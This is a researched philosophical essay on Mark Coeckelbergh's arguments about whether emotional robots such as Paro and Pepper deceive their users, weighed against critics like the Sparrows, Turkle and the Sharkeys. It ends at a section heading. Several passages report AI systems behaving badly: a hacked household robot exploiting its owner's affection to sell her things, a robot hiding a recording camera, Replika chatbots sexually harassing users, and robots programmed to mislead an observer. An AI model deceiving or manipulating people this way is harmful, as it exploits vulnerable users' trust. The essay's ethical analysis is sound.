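# Mark Coeckelbergh on emotional robots, deception and anthropomorphism

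## The objection that emotional robots deceive people

A social robot interacts with people through speech, gesture, gaze or touch. Some social robots also behave as if they had emotions, for example by purring when petted or sulking when neglected. Writers on the ethics of robotics call these machines emotional robots, a name that leaves open whether they feel anything. The deception objection, a common complaint about such robots, is that they deceive their users. Someone who spends time with one may come to feel that it likes her or needs her, when nothing in the machine corresponds to that feeling. Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher of technology, has questioned this objection in papers from 2012, 2018 and 2022. He shares some of the unease behind it but doubts that "deception" is the right name for that unease.

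### Paro, and why designers add emotions

Much of the argument concerns Paro, a small, fur-covered robot seal that care homes give to older residents to hold and talk to. Its sensors detect whether someone is stroking it gently or roughly, and its behaviour changes to match. After watching residents use Paro, the sociologist Sherry Turkle (2006) reported in *Diary* that it can also locate a voice and make eye contact with the speaker. She took Paro into nursing homes in Massachusetts over several years. In *Alone Together*, Turkle (2011) describes a meeting at MIT in spring 2009 where Paro's inventor, Takanori Shibata, presented it to an American audience. Denmark had just ordered a thousand for its elder-care homes, and each robot cost about $6,000. Shibata insisted that Paro was not a toy, saying that it understood some five hundred English words and calmed people in distress. A nurse in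 the audience objected that she and her colleagues had worked for years to stop people treating the old as children and that Paro was a fancier teddy bear, but nobody took up her point.

Coeckelbergh begins *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2012) with the usual reasons for giving robots emotions. Emotional displays make robots easier to deal with, so people accept them more readily. Some robots also need these displays to do their job. If care includes emotional communication, a care robot without them does only part of the work. He adds his own reason, which is that a robot that merely followed moral rules, with no emotional responses, would resemble a psychopath.

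Displays of need are especially powerful. Turkle left four My Real Babies, robotic dolls that act as if they need care, in a nursing home over a summer, and found seven when she came back because the staff had bought more on eBay. She thinks the dolls appealed to old people because they receive care all day but have very little they can reliably take care of. The dolls and Paro both rely on anthropomorphism, the habit of ascribing human characteristics to nonhuman things. People do this unprompted with cars and vacuum cleaners, and emotional robots encourage it.

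Supporters of emotional robots argue that ageing societies will not have enough carers. Critics distrust this economic argument, and their distrust shows throughout their writing on deception.

### The critics' case

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, gave the objection its best-known form. Their paper *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow 2006) starts from the premise that robots are not capable of friendship, love or concern, though they may be able to simulate them. When feeling loved by a robot makes a resident happier, they argue, it is usually because she takes the robot to have properties it lacks. She may say so outright or show it only in how she reacts.

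The Sparrows find two things wrong with this. The lesser is that the resident fails in her own "duty to see the world as it is". The greater concerns her well-being, because most people want to be loved, not just to believe that they are. The Sparrows borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a machine could give you a convincing illusion of a much better life. Most people would refuse to live in it, even though they would feel happier there, which suggests that they care how the world is as well as how it feels. A resident who wanted company and got an imitation has not got what she wanted, however content she looks, and the Sparrows call this a harm. They add that anyone who sets out to deceive her for her own good is managing her like an object, which breaches the Kantian duty to respect people as ends in themselves.

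The argument applies only when people benefit from a robot because they hold false beliefs about it, so it does not cover a resident who calms down because stroking fur is soothing. The Sparrows address this case in a footnote. They grant that people might enjoy a robot without any illusions about it, but think the pleasure would probably be slight and short-lived, like that of an interesting view from the window. This is a guess about how people will behave, and experiments could show it to be wrong. The Sparrows also grant that if robots ever came to feel love or friendship, there would presumably be nothing wrong with relationships between robots and people. They object to robots displaying feelings they don't have. While that remains the case, they would let older people decide which uses to accept, through a deliberative poll in which a representative group hears from roboticists and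 critics before voting. They expected the group to reject most of the proposed uses.

Turkle bases her version of the objection on fieldwork. She describes a woman in a nursing home outside Boston whose son had broken off contact with her. While sitting with Paro, the woman came to believe that the robot was depressed too. She stroked it, told it that things were tough out there, and tried to comfort herself by comforting it. Turkle writes that Paro "understood nothing". The woman felt understood because the robot pushed what Turkle calls Darwinian buttons. It used eye contact and similar signals, which came only from creatures capable of a relationship in the world where humans evolved. Turkle describes the exchange as fundamentally deceitful, and asks whether something can be good for us in the "feel good" sense and bad morally.

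People seem to respond emotionally to a robot even when they know how it works. Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, recounts a study in which thirty children, aged five to thirteen, met Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. One of its arms was broken, and the children fussed over the "wound" and wanted to sing to cheer it up. Cog's principal developer then showed each child its inner workings, down to the long list of instructions scrolling on a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for its attention again. Turkle sees this as one-sided, with people acting out both halves of a relationship. Another person may disappoint you but could have cared, she argues, whereas the idea of a robot reciprocating is "pure fantasy".

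Turkle's deeper worry is that people will learn to accept the performance of care as care enough. Miriam, aged seventy-two, confided in her Paro while the nurses looked on with approval. At a symposium on "caring machines", a physician told Turkle that a computer that talks to you when you are lonely is caring in just the way that a machine for cutting toenails is. She took such remarks as a sign of this new standard. Not all of her own observations point to that future, though. When residents could choose between a robot and one of her research assistants, most chose the assistant.

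Matthias Scheutz, who builds and studies social robots, argues in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* (2011) that people become attached to robots that can form no attachment in return, which leaves them open to exploitation. In an example from his abstract, a hacker takes over a household robot and uses its owner's affection for it to sell her things. Empathy and guilt will often stop a human friend from doing this, but Scheutz points out that a robot will most likely not feel bad about it. The trick can work even if the owner isn't mistaken about anything, because she may know that her robot is a machine and still find it hard to refuse. Unusually among critics, Scheutz suggests giving complex robots the kind of emotional processing that could one day amount to real feelings about themselves and others.

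### Belief, intention and harm

"Deception" in this debate can mean that the user believes something false, that someone intended her to believe it, or that she is worse off as a result. These do not always occur together, and much of the disagreement over Paro comes from confusing them. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, do the most to distinguish them.

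Hardly anyone thinks Paro is a live seal, and the philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper conclude that its use involves no deception, since it can comfort people who don't believe it is alive. The Sharkeys reply that the illusion of a mind is enough. Someone who thinks the robot cares about her has a false belief, even if she knows it isn't a seal. This seems right, but it is often hard to tell what a user believes. Turkle met a man of seventy-six, Andy, who assured her that his My Real Baby was a toy and not really alive. He also rubbed its back, told it he loved it and asked whether it loved him. We could say that Andy was deceived, that he was pretending, or that he was doing something neither word quite describes. The Sparrows' argument applies to him only if he was deceived, while Turkle's unease doesn't depend on which description is right.

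It also matters what the false belief is about. In *Robot Betrayal*, John Danaher distinguishes a robot's display of feelings it does not have from its concealment of abilities it does have. He regards concealment as a betrayal, as when a robot turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. He thinks the display of feelings, which is what Paro's critics have in mind, is in most cases not deception at all.

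The makers' intentions are easier to establish. On the Sharkeys' account, Paro's makers wanted a therapeutic object that would remind people of a pet and relieve their stress, and did not plan to make anyone believe it was a real seal. This counts in Paro's favour for Sorell and Draper, who think deception requires an intentionally created false belief. The Sharkeys think the question remains open, because deception can happen without anyone intending it. For example, birds could safely eat the viceroy butterfly, but it deceives them without intending to because it has the markings of the monarch, which they avoid. Similarly, some people with dementia take ordinary baby dolls for real babies and give up their own beds to them, although the manufacturer only meant to make a toy. If the Sharkeys are right, designers cannot clear themselves by pointing to good intentions. However, the lack of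 intent also weakens the Sparrows' Kantian charge, which is against people who mean to deceive, though not their argument about well-being, which doesn't require intent.

The Sharkeys judge whether a deception is wrong by the harm it does. They accept that robot pets such as Paro can improve the health and well-being of vulnerable users. But they warn that relatives may visit less because the robot seems to be company enough, users may confide things they would not want passed on, and authorities may give robots decisions that robots cannot make. They acknowledge that much of what they fear for children is speculation, because nobody could ethically raise a child among robots to find out. The CNRS Ethics Committee (2024), which advises France's national research organisation, was still calling for large, long-term studies of how people's relationships with "their" social robots affect attachment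 and autonomy.

No such study could test the harm the Sparrows describe, because they think a resident may be worse off even if every measure of her mood improves. Researchers can, however, measure the loss of human contact by counting visits and staff hours. The Sparrows expect both to fall, because staffing takes up 75 to 80 per cent of operating costs in Australian high-care homes and managers are under pressure to cut it. But this danger has little to do with deception, since a robot that regularly told residents it was a machine could replace a nurse just as well.

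### Coeckelbergh's part in the debate

Coeckelbergh wrote his first papers on the subject at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, where he was assistant professor of philosophy from 2007 to 2014. He then became professor of technology and social responsibility at De Montfort University in Britain. He has been Professor of Philosophy of Media and Technology at the University of Vienna since December 2015, according to the university's CV for him. He also holds a research chair at the Czech Academy of Sciences and sits on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, according to the bio on his website.

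His doubts about the objection go back to two articles from 2010. In *Moral appearances*, Coeckelbergh (2010) asked whether anyone could build a moral robot if morality depends on emotions. Existing robots lack consciousness and feelings, so they fail the usual tests for having emotions, and it is unclear how anyone could show that a future robot passed them. He proposed that robots might instead learn to create the appearance of emotion and of full morality. He answered the worry that this would be deceptive by arguing that human morality relies on such appearances too.

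The other article, *Artificial companions* (Coeckelbergh, 2010), dealt with deception directly. In it, Coeckelbergh argued that a robot can become a companion only if people can feel empathy for it, which requires the robot to mirror human vulnerability. He sympathised with the intuition that such a robot deceives people, but he put the burden of proof on those who defend that intuition. He thought they still had to account for several things they had taken for granted, including a clear line between the natural and the artificial and a workable concept of deception.

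Coeckelbergh's three later papers take up that challenge in different ways. *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, written for *Transactions on Affective Computing*, breaks the objection into three conditions that emotional communication is supposed to meet. *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* is in the 2018 volume of *Ethics and Information Technology* but went online on 19 October 2017. In it, Coeckelbergh replaces the vocabulary of deception with that of stage magic and performance. *Three Responses to Anthropomorphism in Social Robotics* went online on 22 March 2021, though readers generally date it to 2022. There he looks for a position between treating robots as mere tools and welcoming them as "others".

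Coeckelbergh does not claim in these arguments that robots feel anything, and he does not hold that emotional robots are ethically harmless. He says explicitly in the 2012 paper that his criticism of the word "deceptive" does not show that they are harmless, and he fully agrees with the Sparrows that using a robot to reduce human contact in elderly care is a moral problem.

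## A companion robot in a care home: the 2012 analysis

Suppose a care home gives a resident named Edith a furry robot much like Paro. It lifts its head when she speaks and wriggles when she strokes it. Edith's memory is good. She charges the robot every night and knows it is not an animal, but she also believes that it is fond of her. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, Coeckelbergh distinguishes three claims people make when they say that such a robot deceives someone like Edith: that it intends to deceive her with its emotions, that its emotions are not real, and that it pretends to be a kind of thing it is not.

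He calls the claims related but logically independent. A confidence trickster who feigns love, for example, makes the first two true and the third false, because he is the kind of creature he appears to be. A defender of Edith's robot therefore has to answer all three claims, since a critic needs only one.

### Three conditions modelled on Habermas

Coeckelbergh turns each claim into a condition that people take for granted when they share feelings with someone. He draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who described an "ideal speech situation" in which people are swayed only by the better argument. Habermas held that people must presume such conditions to argue freely and understand one another, even though real discussions often fall short of them. Coeckelbergh calls his own theory an "emotion-centered cousin" of this one, with free emotional exchange in place of free argument.

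On this theory, when Edith responds to her robot she presupposes that it does not mean to deceive her, that its emotions are real and that it is not posing as something else. Coeckelbergh calls these conditions good intention, emotional authenticity and ontological authenticity. They are also demands on the other party. In the manuscript sent to the journal's reviewers, he words the second as "Make sure your emotions are real." If a condition is not met, the two sides do not reach mutual understanding and the exchange at least partly fails.

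Coeckelbergh thinks that anyone who makes the deception objection must be relying on this, perhaps without noticing, but he does not endorse all of it himself. Many critics would reject his description of the goal of the exchange. He writes in the same manuscript that the conditions allow mutual emotional understanding, "or at least the appearance thereof", whereas Turkle complained that the woman who confided in Paro got only the appearance.

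### Whether anyone means to deceive her

Coeckelbergh rejects the first claim because intentions require consciousness and existing robots have none, so Edith's robot cannot intend to deceive her. A critic could blame the designers instead, but he thinks they usually want people to find the robot easy to communicate with. Edith responds to how the robot seems, without first checking the designers' motives. He adds that deliberate deception is sometimes permissible when it improves someone's well-being, as with very young children or people with cognitive impairments. For example, he says, nobody objects to showing small children films with talking bears and rabbits.

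Coeckelbergh keeps only good intention from the three conditions. Someone who suspected her dog, or another person, of faking moods could never be sure what any of those moods meant. He concedes that the assumption of good intentions might be an illusion, but thinks social life depends on it.

Sharkey and Sharkey reject the first step of this reply, since they hold that deception needs no intention. Besides the viceroy butterfly, they give the examples of lizards and sharks that feign death, and of black peppered moths, which were harder for predators to see in polluted areas and so came to outnumber speckled ones there. They also follow the philosopher Sissela Bok, who points out that someone who passes on a falsehood she believes has not lied but may still have deceived her listener.

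The animal cases don't fit Edith's robot perfectly. The moth's colouring spread because fooling predators benefits the moth, whereas the robot gains nothing from Edith's affection. Its manufacturer might gain, if displays of affection sell robots and the most effective displays are kept in the next model. In that case the comparison is rather good. Someone could reasonably say that when some people with dementia take dolls for real babies, this is a mistake rather than a deception.

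That choice of word matters little to the Sharkeys, because they judge a deception by the harm it does. If the robot leads Edith's daughter to visit less, the deception is wrong even if everyone meant well. Responsibility then depends on what the makers should have foreseen. The Sharkeys cite the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argues that when a machine says "I love you", its makers can foresee the deception without intending it. They also blame marketing, such as claims that the toy robot Cozmo has "real emotions".

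They propose a rule modelled on the regulation of medicines. Manufacturers would have to provide evidence that a robot does no psychological harm, and the rule would prohibit its use in the care of babies, young children or vulnerable older people until convincing evidence showed a benefit. In his 2010 article on companions, Coeckelbergh puts the burden of proof on those who object. Both sides accept that some deceptions do no harm, but they disagree about who has to prove that a particular deception is harmless, and this matters more in practice than their disagreement over intention.

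### Whether the robot's affection is real

Coeckelbergh takes the second claim more seriously. He assumes that by "real" emotions the critics mean authentic ones, and suggests that an emotion might be authentic because it comes from a living body or because it expresses an inner self.

On the first meaning, Edith's robot fails because its displays are artificial. Coeckelbergh accepts a strict division between the natural and the artificial for the sake of argument, but he asks why it should decide what is morally acceptable. People respond emotionally to artificially generated characters in films and games, and most of us see nothing wrong with that. If Edith enjoys her time with the robot, he thinks it would be correct but beside the point to call its emotions deceptive in the sense of "artificially generated". Their artificial origin might become relevant if the exchange started to go badly,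 but someone would still have to show that it caused the problem.

On the second meaning, he argues that the robot has no inner self to contrast with the one it displays. Programmers could give it several characters, and none would be truer than the others. He doubts that humans are very different. The cognitive scientist Francisco Varela drew on Buddhism, Taoism and Confucianism to argue that people have at most a "virtual self". Coeckelbergh also says that the ideal of being true to one's inner feelings is fairly recent. He traces it to Romantic artists, writers and philosophers, and says that the ancients had no such idea of an inner self. Critics therefore cannot simply assume that human emotions have this kind of authenticity and then fault robots for lacking it.

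However, Coeckelbergh leaves out a simpler meaning of "real", on which an emotion is real if someone feels it. A Buddhist who denies that there is a lasting self can still tell a friend who feels affection from one who is acting. The critics seem to have this difference in mind. The Sparrows, for instance, would accept love between people and robots that really felt it, so a biological origin cannot be what matters to them. When Edith says that the robot is fond of her, she thinks it feels something for her, and she probably has no theory of the self in mind either.

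Coeckelbergh also asks whether an artificial origin matters if people enjoy the exchange. The Sparrows' argument about well-being, based on Nozick's thought experiment, suggests that it can. Coeckelbergh quotes the Sparrows on delusion and on the duty to see the world as it is, but does not answer this argument.

His film example is weaker than it seems, because people who cry over a film know it is fiction. Even if they care about a character, they don't normally think the character cares about them. Edith's belief is about her own relationship with the robot, and she may act on it by staying in her room to keep the robot company. Very young children might believe that a cartoon rabbit is their friend, but few people would treat an adult like a three-year-old.

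People with dementia are not a good comparison for Edith either. Carers sometimes go along with a false belief because correcting it would cause distress and the person would soon forget the correction. This may be kind, but it depends on the person being unable to make use of the truth. Edith, however, could hear that the robot feels nothing and decide whether to go on treating it as a friend. People with dementia are also less protected, as they may not be able to see through the robot or notice if someone uses it to exploit them. The Sharkeys therefore want stricter rules for such users.

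### Whether it is really a machine

The third claim is that Edith's robot pretends to be a creature with feelings when it is really a machine. Coeckelbergh says this claim requires a separation between what a thing is and how it appears, which he traces to Plato. He opposes this separation by drawing on phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that studies the world as people experience it. Phenomenologists such as Martin Heidegger deny that anyone can view reality from outside all human perspectives. In Coeckelbergh's version, the robot appears as a machine to an engineer in a laboratory and as a companion to Edith in her armchair. He compares these appearances to *Gestalts*, ways of seeing a whole that nobody can experience at the same time, like the duck and the rabbit in the drawing that can be seen as either. On this view, someone who calls the robot a "mere machine" picks one appearance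 and dismisses the other.

This reply goes too far if it means that the two descriptions are equally good for every purpose. Suppose Edith believes that the robot misses her while she is at lunch. The staff switch it off when she leaves, and the engineer can explain why nothing happens in it until they switch it on again. The machine description is better for predicting what the robot will do, and we can see this without a view from nowhere. A phenomenologist could answer that people want more from a description than prediction. That may be so, but "It missed me" is partly a claim about what happened in the room while Edith was out.

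Coeckelbergh has a second argument for readers who prefer Plato. He says that even if the robot really is just a machine, it isn't always relevant to tell this to someone who loves it. It might be relevant if the person had given up all human contact, but he expects, without offering evidence, that such cases will be rare.

Critics of care robots often accuse the people who hand them out of paternalism, for deciding what is good for residents regardless of what the residents want. Coeckelbergh replies that a philosopher who tells Edith that her experience is an illusion also claims to know better than she does. He doesn't say that this is always wrong, only that it needs further justification. The charge of paternalism is fair against anyone who would take Edith's robot away for her own good, but it seems unfair to someone who answers honestly when she asks whether the robot likes her, because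 that person leaves the decision to her.

### Appropriate emotions instead of authentic ones

Coeckelbergh suggests that in future people may want to drop both authenticity conditions, though he describes this as speculation, not as a conclusion from his arguments. Emotional responses would then have to be appropriate to their social context. He says nobody can write the criteria for this in advance, so people and robots would have to learn them in particular situations. This rests on his view that emotions are communal from the beginning, rather than starting inside separate individuals who then exchange them. People form what they call their inner life partly through these shared emotions, he argues.

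The idea is easiest to apply to simple cases. A service robot that carries trays may need only a friendly face. A more personal robot needs emotional displays that seem deeper, and it must adapt them to the people around it. It might be appropriate for Edith's robot to perk up when she strokes it, but inappropriate for it to whimper when she leaves to meet her daughter.

But it is not clear who decides what is appropriate. Turkle's physician, who likened a caring computer to a toenail-cutting machine, had already adopted his own standard. A care home where everyone thought like him might find it appropriate to leave Edith alone with her robot all day. If standards of appropriateness come only from the context, they can't easily be used to criticise that context. Similarly, Coeckelbergh says he does not know whether a change of values that made people comfortable with emotional robots would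 be good, because we have only our present values to judge it by.

Most people still think in what Coeckelbergh calls Platonic and Romantic terms, and may well regard a robot with obviously superficial emotions as deceptive. In the review manuscript he therefore guesses that, for now, robots designed for emotional communication should display emotions that appear to express what they "really feel inside". He also advises designers who want people to trust their robots to build ones that people will not see as deceptive.

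A critic could object that this advice makes deception more effective. Edith's robot feels nothing, so making its affection look heartfelt makes her more likely to believe something false and removes the signs that might have led her to doubt it. The Sharkeys quote the opposite advice from a British research council, which warns in its principles of robotics against deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users and says of robots that "their machine nature should be made transparent".

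Coeckelbergh could reply that he is describing what people now need to trust a robot, not what would be ideal. His advice also allows plainer designs, since he says that many situations call for no more than a friendly appearance. But people can trust a robot that is not trustworthy, as Scheutz's example of the hacked household robot shows. Scheutz suggested legally requiring robots to keep reminding users that they are machines without emotions. The Sharkeys doubt that this would stop people from becoming attached, and think it might spoil the comfort that a therapeutic robot gives.

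### What people say about such robots

If people have to learn in practice which emotional responses are appropriate, it makes sense to ask those involved. In 2016, Coeckelbergh published a survey with psychologists and roboticists on the use of robots in therapy for autistic children. Frenkel, Kirst and colleagues (2025) report in *Stakeholder acceptance of a robot-assisted social training scenario for autistic children* that 85 per cent of the survey's 416 respondents, who were caregivers, therapists, teachers and autism specialists, approved of using robots in autism therapy and diagnosis. Coeckelbergh and his co-authors still advised against replacing therapists with robots, and suggested that animal-like robots might be less problematic than very human-looking ones.

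He also co-authored a companion survey that year, *Robot Enhanced Therapy for Children with Autism Disorders* (Peca, Coeckelbergh and colleagues, 2016). Most respondents accepted robots as assistants to therapists but opposed using them without a therapist present. Many were undecided about whether robots should relate to children as humans do.

Later results are more mixed. Frenkel and colleagues showed 123 autistic adults, professionals and caregivers videos of a training programme for autistic children, led either by Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, or by a character on a tablet. Seventy-two of them gave the robot a high acceptance score, but the tablet had the higher average, at 71 out of 100 against 62 for the robot. About 15 per cent raised ethical concerns about the robot and about 8 per cent about the tablet. These surveys measure what adults think is acceptable, which bears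 on appropriateness, but not what the children believe about the robot.

A field study by van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, comes closer to Edith's situation. They recruited seventeen people from two retirement villages and analysed data from fourteen, aged 61 to 90. Each participant had eight sessions of five to eight minutes with the robot Pepper over four weeks, and heard about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. Ten people had four sessions with a neutral version of the robot and four with an emotional one, in varying order, while the other four people met only the neutral version. The emotional version changed its voice, head position and arm movements to seem happy or sad.

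The researchers compared the same people's answers about the two versions and found that the emotional displays made no significant difference to how they accepted or perceived the robot, or to how attached they were to it. The ten saw Pepper as more of a social being than the four did, but with so few people and so many questionnaire scales, this could easily be chance. Attachment was mostly low to medium and did not grow over time. Two people, both from the group that had met the emotional version, scored high on attachment at the first measurement and stayed high.

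At the end, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper was deceptive. Eleven people said no, mostly because they thought of it as a machine or a tool. Three said yes, but all three found the deception acceptable because a robot without emotions would have been too machine-like and unpleasant. The two highly attached participants were among these three.

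Most people in the study did not feel that the robot was deceiving them, which gives Coeckelbergh some support. But asking people is a poor way to find out whether they have been deceived. The two who were most attached to Pepper were also content to be deceived, which would worry the Sparrows. We can also learn little from the study about lonely residents. Thirteen of the fourteen participants were married or in a relationship and said they were not lonely, Pepper talked mostly about monuments, and van Maris and colleagues had deliberately kept its emotional displays mild.

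Longer attachments are harder to study. *The robot that stayed* reports follow-up interviews with families who still had a social robot after four years. The interviewers saw no acute distress at the thought of parting with it, though one child became tearful when recalling how much they used to love it.

The researchers in the retirement villages had also collected data that did not depend on what people said. In a second paper, *A New Perspective on Robot Ethics through Investigating Human–Robot Interactions*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2021) report that almost none of it helped. On video, people reacted to what Pepper said and not to its emotions, for example by laughing at their own bad guesses about the length of the Great Wall of China. Changes in their voices followed no consistent pattern, and their heart rhythms did not differ between the two versions of the robot. The skin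 sensors had worked on the researchers and their colleagues but gave unusable readings from the participants. The team concluded that there seemed to be no adequate tools for measuring the ethical impact of long-term contact with social robots, and asked whether researchers should keep developing these robots without such tools.

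## A talking machine as a stage performance: the 2018 proposal

In 2012, Coeckelbergh tested the charge of deception piece by piece. In *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, he goes further and tries to describe what happens between people and talking machines without using the word “deception”. His examples include voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which give the impression that a person is speaking.

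Suppose Tom, who lives alone, has a voice assistant. He asks it about the weather, thanks it, and wishes it good night, and it wishes him good night too. Tom knows that the voice comes from a company's software and would say so if asked.

### The magician's two realities

Coeckelbergh starts from *Principles, Techniques, and Ethics of Stage Magic and their Application to Human Interface Design*, a 1993 paper by Bruce Tognazzini, a software designer who had worked for Apple. Tognazzini thought interface designers could learn from magicians. He wrote that a magic trick consists of two simultaneous acts, one in the magician's reality, where a hand slips a coin into a pocket, and one in the spectators' reality, where the coin vanishes. Much of the craft is timing, because a magician can do the real work before the audience starts looking for it or after they assume it is over.

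Tognazzini also thought magicians and designers had a duty to be honest. A magician plays a character with supernatural powers but, outside the theatre, does not claim to have them. Similarly, designers may give a computer a warm and intelligent character, but people will eventually discover that the machine is "nothing but a very fast idiot", and they should not feel used when they do. Coeckelbergh develops this into an ethics of honesty, in which illusions are acceptable if users know they are illusions. Tom's assistant may wish him good night, as long as its design and advertising make clear what it is.

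Coeckelbergh finds this view attractive but thinks companies fall short of it. He says researchers may happily show their tricks in the laboratory, but companies hide them in the robots they sell. Honest companies would have the awkward job of selling an illusion while explaining how it works.

Coeckelbergh objects that the view depends on Platonic dualism, the sharp division between reality and appearance that he had already opposed in 2012. In Plato's story of the cave, prisoners take shadows on a wall for the real world, and only a philosopher who has been outside knows that they are shadows. Tognazzini's designer makes the shadows and knows the truth, while the users just watch. Coeckelbergh thinks this misdescribes how people live with such devices. Tom hears that it will rain and takes an umbrella, without experiencing his kitchen as real and the conversation as an illusion.

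Tognazzini could accept all of this. A theatre audience doesn't experience two realities during a coin trick either, but the distinction between them matters afterwards, when someone asks what happened to the coin.

### From illusion to co-performance

Coeckelbergh builds his alternative from process, narrative and performance. He begins with process because Tognazzini, in describing two realities, considers time only to contrast the "actual" time of a trick with the time when it seems to happen. Coeckelbergh prefers to say that the programmer and the user each have their own timing within a single process. The second that Tom spends waiting for an answer is as much a part of this process as the computation.

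The two sides also have different narratives. In the engineer's narrative a server processes a recording, while in Tom's he has a chat before bed. Coeckelbergh considers neither more real than the other, and he sees them as connected, because the code helps to determine what can happen in Tom's. His example is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players hunt imaginary creatures in actual streets. A player who crosses the road to catch one has a single experience that includes both the creature and the traffic. But the example also shows why people hold on to the distinction Coeckelbergh wants to drop, since the player can safely ignore the creature but not a lorry.

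The last concept comes from Tognazzini, who noted that magicians call what they do on stage an act, not an illusion. Coeckelbergh adds that an act needs spectators who interpret it, and that users do more than spectators. Tom starts the conversations and treats what he hears as replies. Coeckelbergh therefore calls the interaction a co-performance by designer, user and machine. The company that wants Tom's data is performing too. Turkle had used "performance" to criticize care that a machine only acts out, but Coeckelbergh uses the word neutrally.

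He then replaces the question "What is real and what is illusory?" with "What is going on?", and asks whether what is going on is good for the people involved. They might want a machine to perform lawn-mowing but not friendship, or accept friendship with robots for adults but not for young children. Tognazzini would ask whether the makers of Tom's assistant had been honest about it, while Coeckelbergh would ask what character they had created, what part it gave Tom to play, and perhaps whether Tom still rings his sister.

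This is an improvement in Tom's case, because he has no false belief to correct. Much now depends, though, on what counts as good, which Coeckelbergh leaves open. He lets people bring their own criteria, including the objective elements of welfare that Robert Sparrow has proposed for aged care. But anyone who agrees with the Sparrows that feeling loved is not enough has to ask whether the love is real, the question Coeckelbergh hoped to avoid.

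### How a performance succeeds or fails

On Coeckelbergh's account, a performance of emotion succeeds when the user experiences the machine as having emotions, not just as appearing to have them. It fails when other people, or the same user at another time, say that the emotions are not real. It can succeed with one group and fail with another. He says that a philosopher who calls the performance deception is giving a counter-performance and has no neutral position outside it.

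He adds that failure need not matter if everyone knew it was a show, but that it does matter if someone claimed the machine had emotions. The second point is hard to explain without the idea of truth. If an advertiser told Tom that his assistant really cared about him, the trouble would be that the claim was false, and it would still be false if every customer believed it.

In 2018 Coeckelbergh thought that machines failed at performing love and friendship. He insisted on judging them by their performance, not by theories about what computers can do. His verdict was reasonable for voice assistants, but it is harder to maintain for companion chatbots, which use language models to play a friend or partner. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), by Voinea, Register and colleagues, describes Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. She chose his personality,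 and the chatbot added other details, including two other lovers. Ayrin has said that she doesn't believe Leo is real, but that "the effects that he has on my life are real".

By Coeckelbergh's test, Leo succeeds while Ayrin is chatting with him and fails when she says that he isn't real, even though nothing has gone wrong in between. Voinea and colleagues offer a simpler description, taken from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which the chatbot's text is a prop in a game of make-believe, like a cup that children use as a stethoscope when they play doctor. Ayrin can have strong feelings inside the game without believing anything false. This account keeps the difference between fiction and fact, and it fits what she says about herself.

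If many users now find chatbots successful as partners, Coeckelbergh could accept that machines can perform love, since he has ruled out appeals to what they are made of or can compute. He could also say that success is not enough, because he wants to judge a performance by its ethical quality and consequences as well. The second answer seems better, but it means he can no longer argue against giving machines such roles on the grounds that they fail at love. Anyone who objects to such a role would have to show that the particular relationship does harm.

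### Who is responsible for the show

Coeckelbergh argues that if users help to create the performance, they share responsibility for it. Designers are responsible for the stories and roles their products make possible. He wants them to think through worst cases and to leave a design "open" enough for people to use it in their own way. But neither designers nor users fully control what happens, so both are responsible only to a limited extent.

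Sharkey and Sharkey accept the comparison with a magic show for people who know something about robotics and can enjoy the performance while looking for clues about how it works. They doubt that it applies to young children or to older people with cognitive limitations. Suppose Tom's four-year-old granddaughter asks the assistant whether it gets lonely at night. She takes part in the performance as much as Tom does, but she can hardly share responsibility for it when she doesn't know it is a performance. Coeckelbergh does ask whether such performances are good for young children and for older people with limited cognitive abilities. But the girl, unlike Tom, doesn't know what the machine is, and the language of deception describes this kind of difference well.

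Even adults may have less choice than the word "co-performer" suggests. The Sharkeys cite evidence that lonely people are more likely to see human qualities in things, and point out that a machine that seems needy is hard to resist. They therefore hold makers and marketers partly responsible even when users willingly go along with the illusion.

Voinea and colleagues agree that users and chatbots create the fiction together, but they put more of the responsibility on companies. On their account, people are responsible for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and taken steps to prevent. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, suicides among young men reportedly rose. Goethe could have brought out a revised edition, but he could not change the copies people already had or see how they were reading them. Game developers can watch for harmful patterns of play and issue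 updates. Chatbot companies can monitor individual conversations as they happen and change how the chatbot behaves. When the company behind the companion app Replika found that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, it cut back their erotic role play. A company may not be able to predict a chatbot's next sentence, but it can notice when the same kind of harm keeps happening.

This is compatible with Coeckelbergh's view, since he never says that designers and users share responsibility equally. But "co-performance" suggests two actors on a stage, whereas designers can monitor every conversation and change a user's chatbot overnight. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) describes users who were distressed after such changes and wondered what had happened to their "friends" and "lovers".

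Coeckelbergh also gives machines an active part in the performance, but he thinks that only humans can be responsible for it. When a machine tries to perform responsibility, it fails, and people notice: "We do not receive a response. The machine performs a reaction." If Tom complains that his assistant gave him the wrong time for a train, he gets an apology that he can probably tell is a stock one. A chatbot today can explain its mistake and promise to check next time, and some users surely experience this as a response. If their experience settles the matter, the machine has started to be responsible. Otherwise, something about the machine must rule this out, perhaps that it has nothing to lose and no way to make amends. But Coeckelbergh wanted to avoid arguing from a machine's properties. He concedes that a full defence of humans' special place would need a separate discussion.

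The Sharkeys reach the same conclusion by looking at how the machines work. In one study, robots seemed to deceive an observer about which route they had taken. The programmer had written the deceptive behaviour by hand, so the Sharkeys hold the programmer responsible rather than the robots.

### The power to deceive, and a robot that looks away

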